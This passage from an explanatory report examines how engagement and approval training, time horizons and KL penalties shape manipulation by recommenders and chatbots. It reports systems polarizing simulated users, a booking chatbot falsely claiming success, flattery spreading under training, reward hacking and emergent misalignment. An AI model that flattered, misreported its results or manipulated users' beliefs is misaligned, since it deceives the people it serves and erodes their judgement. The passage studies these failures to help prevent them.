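Looking ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up with items they would not have valued at the start. The myopic recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. The third recommender did best on the two added measures, as expected, since it trained on them. A myopic recommender with the same three-part score reached only 3.61 and 3.10 on those measures, so looking ahead helped to protect users' earlier tastes when the score was better.

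In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender that showed each simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicked on left-wing posts 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research into polarization, that seeing posts from the opposing side would make such a user more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a maximum of 75%.

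The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify a user's political side. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half, and did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, so it served their existing preferences. It used the same strategy on users who had not appeared in its training.

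Showing right-wing posts to a strong-left user can increase total clicks. Each post loses 0.3 expected clicks, which adds up to a little over two in the second quarter, but raising the click rate from 40% to the maximum would gain about five in the second half. A recommender that optimized only for the next click would have no reason to accept the early loss.

However, the recommender could have scored well without manipulating users. A simple rule that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most-clicked source scored about as high. But the recommender settled on the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it. The researchers built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, so the experiment shows what a recommender can learn if that effect exists, but not how large the effect is in real people.

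### How far ahead real recommenders look

These experiments would support the case for chatbots more strongly if most deployed recommenders looked ahead. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, though optimizing long-term engagement was a growing trend. Boutilier and colleagues likewise describe recommenders that optimize each recommendation separately. The video app that showed the woman whichever video she would watch longest was myopic too.

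Research has continued to move toward longer horizons. *AURO* (2023) describes a recommender that uses reinforcement learning to optimize user retention instead of immediate reactions. Tests in a short-video simulator measured how soon users came back and what share returned the next day. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to adopt reinforcement learning for recommendations, though that alone does not show how far ahead their systems optimize.

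Developers can choose the time horizon for both systems that select content and systems that write it. For example, a company can train a recommender on single clicks or a chatbot on months of visits.

A longer horizon can also remove some harms. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so counting later visits discourages it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. It warns that the same change could reward a system for encouraging addictive viewing, which takes longer to develop.

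There may be no single cutoff between safe and unsafe horizons. In one constructed example, influencing the user loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is the better strategy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for any other. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 16 steps would find no incentive to influence users and might wrongly conclude that the horizons in between were safe.

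Very long horizons favour influence under fairly general conditions. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a user can change only once, the change is permanent, and everything happens predictably. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change, however much reward it loses at first. The undermining reply meets this condition because the average reward is 0.95 after the change, compared with 0.80 without it.

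### Influence that pays within one reply

Much of the harm from approval training doesn't depend on users coming back. Flattery usually pleases people as they read it. Williams and Carroll's booking chatbot learned to falsely claim success in conversations of one or two exchanges, because the simulated users approved of these claims immediately.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a more general reason why single-reply training can still reward a system for influencing people. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would initially rate this at −100, but seeing the theories makes him a believer, and he would then rate it at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the first from before he believes, it is rewarded for influencing him once the interaction lasts at least three steps. If Bob rates only at the end, one step is enough, because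 he is already a believer when he rates.

A user reads a reply before rating it, so any change the reply makes to their beliefs happens before the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the myopic objective, because RLHF scores one output at a time, and to an objective that uses only the person's final judgement. They suggest that standard RLHF may reward a model for winning over its raters through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

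Recommenders trained on clicks are less exposed to this problem. A person clicks on a video before watching it, so the title and thumbnail can influence the click, but the video itself cannot. Watch time and likes come later, so the video can influence them, just as a chatbot's reply can influence a thumbs-up. Scoring one step at a time may therefore protect a click-trained recommender more than it protects a chatbot.

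### How selection between versions looks ahead

A model trained one reply at a time can still be optimized for later visits if the developer chooses between versions by their long-term results. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its later circumstances, as a model does when it gives the undermining reply.

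The researchers trained agents to care only about the current round, and the agents almost always defected, as intended. They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The training score was unchanged, but copies that happened to cooperate put themselves in better circumstances, earned more and survived. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

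They repeated the test on a simulated news site, where showing an article increased readers' interest in similar ones and readers who disliked the top story visited less. Selecting among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. These extra changes appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%, so selection may be riskier with more capable systems. The simulation was built so that readers would change, so the experiment shows only that selection increased the change.

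Companies make similar choices by hand. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, notes that operators select recommenders to improve some metric, either through human choices or through reinforcement learning. OpenAI did the same when it compared GPT-4o versions by how often users came back daily. Even if a company trains every version on single replies, choosing between versions this way favors whatever brings people back.

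This pressure is weak in any one release. Choosing the best of five versions applies about 0.8 nats of selection by the best-of-n formula, far less than the 10 nats that reinforcement learning can apply to replies. But the pressure can add up over successive releases if the company builds each version on the last winner, as in the example of the rare flattering trait.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If one learner improves its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site. A chatbot company could try something similar by moving users between versions during a test, so that a version that made people dependent would not receive all of their later visits.

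### How memory can mislead single-reply training

Later effects can also affect single-reply scores without any selection between versions. Krueger and colleagues tested a different learning algorithm, also set to optimize only the current round's reward, and it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, most of its cooperative moves followed earlier cooperation and earned good rewards. The algorithm credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

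A chatbot that remembers its users could produce the same error. Suppose a company has logged 1,000 replies, 100 of which undermine the user's judgement. The chatbot tends to treat each user as it did before, so 80 of the undermining replies go to users whose judgement it has already weakened, and who approve of any reply 95% of the time. The other 20 go to new users, who approve of them 70% of the time, so the overall approval rate for undermining replies is 90%. Of the 900 careful replies, 880 go to new users, who approve of them 80% of the time, and 20 go to users with weakened judgement, so the overall rate is about 80%.

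A reward model given only the current conversation would learn to prefer replies that weaken users' judgement, even though those replies get less approval from new users and no more from the rest. It would make this mistake because it would credit each reply with the effects of earlier ones. A reward model that was also given the earlier visits could avoid the mistake by comparing replies to users with similar histories, but nothing would train it to penalize a reply for weakening someone's judgement.

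### Training on whole conversations

Developers may have good reasons to optimize over more than one reply. A tutor or a therapy chatbot can help someone only over many exchanges, and scoring single replies doesn't reward a model for asking a dull question now that would improve its advice later.

Developers can train a model over a whole conversation without rewarding it for changing the rater's mind if they learn a reward model first and leave it fixed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a therapy chatbot trained this way on one user's initial preferences and many simulated turns. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy thoughts, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would have questioned them on his own. Retraining the reward model may not help, because a user whom the chatbot has kept in the same frame of mind may express the same preferences again.

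A fixed reward model doesn't rule out influence either. The paper's example is Derek, who most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that maximizes reward according to his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind, and each one either allows undesirable influence in some example or forbids too much. Under their most cautious proposal, a system is acceptable only if every version of the user, before and after any change, would be at least as well off with it as without it. In Bob's case, only a system that does nothing meets this condition. They conclude that no formula determines which kinds of influence are acceptable, so developers will have to decide.

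### Return visits as a goal

A simpler way to give a chatbot a longer horizon is to measure whether people come back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the company's goal as helping people finish what they came to do, rather than maximizing time spent or clicks. It adds that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes regular use as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

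Return visits are a better signal than clicks in one respect, since people who notice that a chatbot has misled them may stop using it. But return visits also rise if users become dependent. If 2% of users start returning every day instead of every other day because they can no longer make decisions alone, the average daily return rate rises by one percentage point. A version that was slightly more useful to everyone could produce the same increase, so the company could not tell from the total which had happened.

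Success can also lower the number, because the woman has fewer questions for the chatbot once her back is better. Similarly, in Carvalho's toy model, simulated people in a network either cooperate or cheat, and they look for a new contact only when an existing one cheats them. A recommender that suggested cheats therefore produced the most requests for new contacts, and one that suggested cooperators produced the fewest.

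A company can measure return visits without training on them, and OpenAI's statement doesn't say that it trains on them. This distinction matters more for a chatbot than for a recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender used about a quarter of its posts to find out a user's politics and could polarize people only with posts from its three sources. A chatbot with an equally long horizon could learn the same thing from one message and write whatever would change that user most. Scoring single replies therefore probably removes more danger from a chatbot than from a recommender, as long as the company also ignores return visits when choosing between versions.

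## Does staying close to the pretrained model reduce the danger?

Developers can also limit how far approval training moves a chatbot by penalizing KL divergence from its reference model, which learned from medical leaflets, running forums and much other human writing. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty of this kind as a standard way to constrain training. If the penalty works, the woman with the bad back gets advice much like what people already tell each other. A platform that trains a ranking model on engagement from random weights has no earlier model worth staying close to.

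### What the penalty allows

With the penalty, training solves this problem for each prompt:

choose π to maximize (average of r) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from reply a to reply b. The average score changes in proportion to r(b) − r(a), and the penalty changes in proportion to β × [log(π(b)/π₀(b)) − log(π(a)/π₀(a))]. At the best policy no such move helps, so r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives:

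new probability = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Shapira and colleagues used this formula for sycophancy, with the same Z and with their pressure equal to 1/β. If replies score Δ higher when they have a given trait, training multiplies the odds of that trait by exp(Δ/β).

Suppose flattering replies score 2 points higher. On the usual scale for reward models, that means raters would choose the flattering reply 88% of the time. The table shows how common flattery becomes.

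| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | under 0.001% | 0.015% | 2% |

At β = 0.2, a trait that starts in one in 1,000 outputs spreads to almost all of them, and the model ends up about 6.4 nats from the pretrained one. That is less than the 10 nats OpenAI typically reached in 2022 before the true objective began to fall. At β = 0.4, the same trait reaches only 13% of outputs, and the model moves about half a nat. A developer who sets β too low by a factor of two can therefore get a very different model.

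A trait appears in half of all replies when β falls to about Δ / log(1/starting share). In this example, that threshold is 0.29 for a trait that starts in one in 1,000 replies and 0.14 for one that starts in one in a million, so making the trait a thousand times rarer only halves the threshold.

The penalty therefore protects well against replies that the reference model almost never writes, such as one telling the woman that her doctor is plotting against her, but poorly against those it writes now and then, such as praise for her determination. Weaker preferences can still have large effects. Agreeable replies had a 59% win rate in two of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.36. With β = 0.1 on the same scale, a trait with that advantage would rise from 1% to 28% of replies, or from 10% to 81%.

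Even a strong penalty doesn't remove the effect. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, doubling a large β only halves the increase in sycophancy, roughly.

### Omissions and existing habits

The penalty is much larger for adding something rare than for leaving out something common. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the usual form of KL penalty is large when the new model puts a lot of probability where the reference model put little. Suppose the reference model asks about leg pain in half of its replies about backs. Training it never to ask adds a penalty of about 0.7 nats on such a prompt, compared with 6.9 nats for making a one-in-1,000 reply certain. If users dislike the question, the penalty does little to preserve it. Williams and Carroll's advice chatbot made this kind of omission when it learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking.

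The reference model may also flatter people already, as Yang and colleagues found in fine-tuned models, and staying close to it would preserve that flattery. Suppose it flatters in 80% of its replies, and the developer corrects the reward so that honest replies score 1 point higher than flattering ones. With β = 1, the trained model still flatters about 60% of the time.

### When a few replies have enormous scores

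The penalty can fail in a worse way if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that with a heavy-tailed score, policies can earn arbitrarily high average scores while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

A policy can raise its average score a lot while staying close to the reference model if it writes replies with extremely high scores, but only rarely. Suppose the share of the reference model's replies that score above t is 1/t³. A policy that writes a reply scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average score by about 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.15 nats. A policy that writes a reply scoring above a million once in 100,000 cases gets the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Almost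 every user still sees the reference model's ordinary replies, so the true value hardly changes. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the 1% policy would have a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

With light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in the score, so this trick fails. The researchers also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

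That result is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the true score fell. The researchers think it fell because real errors are not independent of the true value, and they show that even a slight dependence can break the guarantee. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad replies exactly but is noisy about middling ones. Its error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to middling replies with large positive errors, so strong optimization ends up with replies no better than average.

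They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a Llama chatbot. The smaller model's scores for random text and the larger model's scores for the chatbot's passages looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

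Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers then searched directly for high-scoring text, using a method that can also find text that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. The best result scored 2.24, while the chatbot's own writing averaged 0.33. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write this text that a model using it in 1% of replies would diverge from the chatbot by about 13 nats. The average score would rise by only about 0.02.

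This search found no exploit that stayed close to the pretrained model, but it covered only two reward models and a tiny part of the possible text. The researchers expect that future rewards might have heavier tails, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. A bounded reward rules out the problem, and a single click or thumbs-up is bounded because it counts at most once. A company that rewarded a model for total views or shares would probably face more risk. The researchers warn that capping a reward can mislead training when the extremes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a huge loss.

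### Close to the model but far from people

Even with ordinary errors, a policy can stay close to the reference model while behaving in ways that people never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, attribute this to the reference model only imitating people. A careful imitator hasn't seen enough to rule out everything the people it learned from never did, so it has to give those behaviors some probability. Approval training can then exploit that probability.

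The main theorem in "RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts actions that maximize the reward. Both programs fit past data equally well, so the imitator has to give the longer one a noticeable probability. A trained agent can therefore switch to maximizing the reward after the event with only a modest increase in KL divergence, however decent the people in the data were. More data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

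Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model that had learned only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and they trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent earned more reward when a small classifier judged the student's replies to be more positive. They first tried the usual fixed penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they instead gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

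With 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then also wrote nothing, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. As judge, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent.

The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the budget, silence was at least as frequent. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per piece of text stays low. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model does only about once in 22,000 attempts.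 Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly wrote nothing. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real people than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

A flattering chatbot might benefit in the same way. After several replies that confirm a user's suspicions, the reference model is likely to continue the pattern, so the penalty for confirming them again is small.

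The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem assumes that a strategy is simple because it maximizes reward, but the silent strategy was simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also far from an ideal imitator, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. They propose replacing the reference model with a more cautious imitator. It would give each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible explanations assigns, and would ask a person for help when those explanations disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build one efficiently enough for practical use.

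### A penalty that rises faster

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest keeping the reference model and changing the penalty. They call a score a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true value on the reference model's own behaviour. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the true value lower than at the start. In one example, a traffic simulator used average speed as the proxy for short journeys. Self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

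Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) and subtracts 1, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. Making a one-in-1,000 reply certain gives a penalty of 999, compared with 6.9 under KL. For a one-in-a-million reply, the penalty is 999,999, compared with 13.8.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true value:

gain in true value ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − c²) × χ²)) / c

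Here c is the correlation between proxy and true value, and both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference model. With a correlation of 0.8, the true value is certain to improve if the proxy gain exceeds 0.6 × √χ². The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't rule out serious harm to a small group such as Williams and Carroll's gameable users.

The formula leads to subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the score. In the flattery example, with a gap of 2 points and a multiplier of 0.1, the rate of flattery does not change if it starts below about one in 400 replies. If it starts above that, every reply ends up flattering. The chi-squared penalty thus protects better than KL against rare behaviour, but no better against common flattery.

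They tested both penalties on a language model. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true value.

| Training | True score (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Each penalty prevented a collapse, and the difference between them was small, though results varied less from run to run with the chi-squared penalty. Both figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, chosen by the true score, which a real developer can't see. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the true score only as stopping early would, so developers may be able to get part of this benefit by stopping early instead.

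Laidlaw and colleagues also found that penalties on single actions can miss harm that builds up over time. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that differed only slightly from the reference at each dose still led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in patients' glucose levels worked much better. For a chatbot trained one reply at a time, the two approaches are equivalent. They would differ for training over whole conversations, since small changes in each reply could add up to a very different outcome for the user.

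### A test on models trained to misbehave

These results concern average scores, not particular harms. The closest test of whether a KL penalty prevents bad behaviour involves emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly elsewhere. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot to imitate subtly harmful answers in four fields, with and without a KL penalty toward the original model. A language model then judged each version's answers to general questions and to new questions in the field it was trained on.

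| Field of the harmful examples | Harmful general answers, no penalty | Harmful general answers, with penalty | Harmful answers in the field, no penalty | Harmful answers in the field, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut harmful general answers by about nine-tenths but was less effective within each field. In medicine, the model still gave harmful answers more than a third of the time, compared with 0.2% before training. This fits how the penalty works, since the gain from a behaviour that every training example encourages can outweigh the penalty. If approval training works similarly, a penalty might stop flattery from spreading to unrelated prompts, the way ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread, while leaving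 most of the flattery in place where users reward it.

The penalty also blocked some useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues gave the chatbot algebra problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, such as a plus sign that no longer meant addition. The model got 30% to 38% of these right after ordinary training, but at most 1% after training with the penalty. The penalty discourages useful departures from the pretrained model as well as harmful ones. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the model did slightly better with the penalty (45% against 42%). In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%, though the test had only 100 problems.

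Mixing in ordinary instruction data reduced the spread about as well as the penalty, without these drawbacks, when the researchers picked examples to which a misaligned model would assign especially low probability. Such examples made up only 5% of the data. Williams and Carroll had much less success with safety examples.

Most of the scores come from single runs, and none of the training used human approval. Kaczér and colleagues also report earlier work in which the misalignment came back after a little training without the penalty. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a doubt about the phenomenon itself. In its experiments, differences in reply length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once.

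### Current practice

Recent training recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Many use GRPO, an algorithm that scores each reply relative to others the model wrote for the same prompt. Its original version included a KL penalty toward a reference model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, keeps the reference frozen and uses a coefficient of 0.1 "to prevent over-optimization". *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which deals with catalysts, keeps the penalty to prevent garbled language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) drops it.

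*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a penalty, GRPO collapsed and errors rose during training in an experiment that gave rewards only at the end of each attempt. For school mathematics, the paper's penalty coefficient was 0.001, a hundredth of ReviewGuard's. A penalty that small can stabilize training but would do little to stop a model from pursuing a reward it had found.

All four are research projects on specialized tasks, so they are weak evidence about how companies train chatbots on approval. Meta's AdLlama is closer to that case, and Meta relied on both a KL penalty and a careful choice of which saved version to release.

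### When the reference model moves

The reference model need not be the original pretrained model. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that some versions of GRPO measure divergence from the current policy, and its own experiments used a recent snapshot. Such a penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move from the original. The same is true if a company trains each release from the previous one and penalizes only the divergence between the two.

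Suppose the company uses a cautious β of 1 for every release, and flattery keeps its 2-point advantage. Then each release multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(2), or about 7.4.

| Release | Flattering replies | Divergence from previous release | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 2 | 5% | 0.06 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 3 | 29% | 0.29 nats | 1.4 nats |
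| 4 | 75% | 0.45 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 5 | 96% | 0.16 nats | 6.4 nats |

The fifth release has as much flattery as a single round of training at β = 0.2 would produce, although no release is more than half a nat from the one before. A reviewer who compares each release only with the one before would see only small changes. Like the earlier example of a rare trait, this one assumes that flattery's advantage stays constant.

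A company can avoid this drift by keeping the original model as the reference for every release. But the penalty then also applies to everything useful that later models have learned, so the company has to weaken the penalty or accept slower progress.
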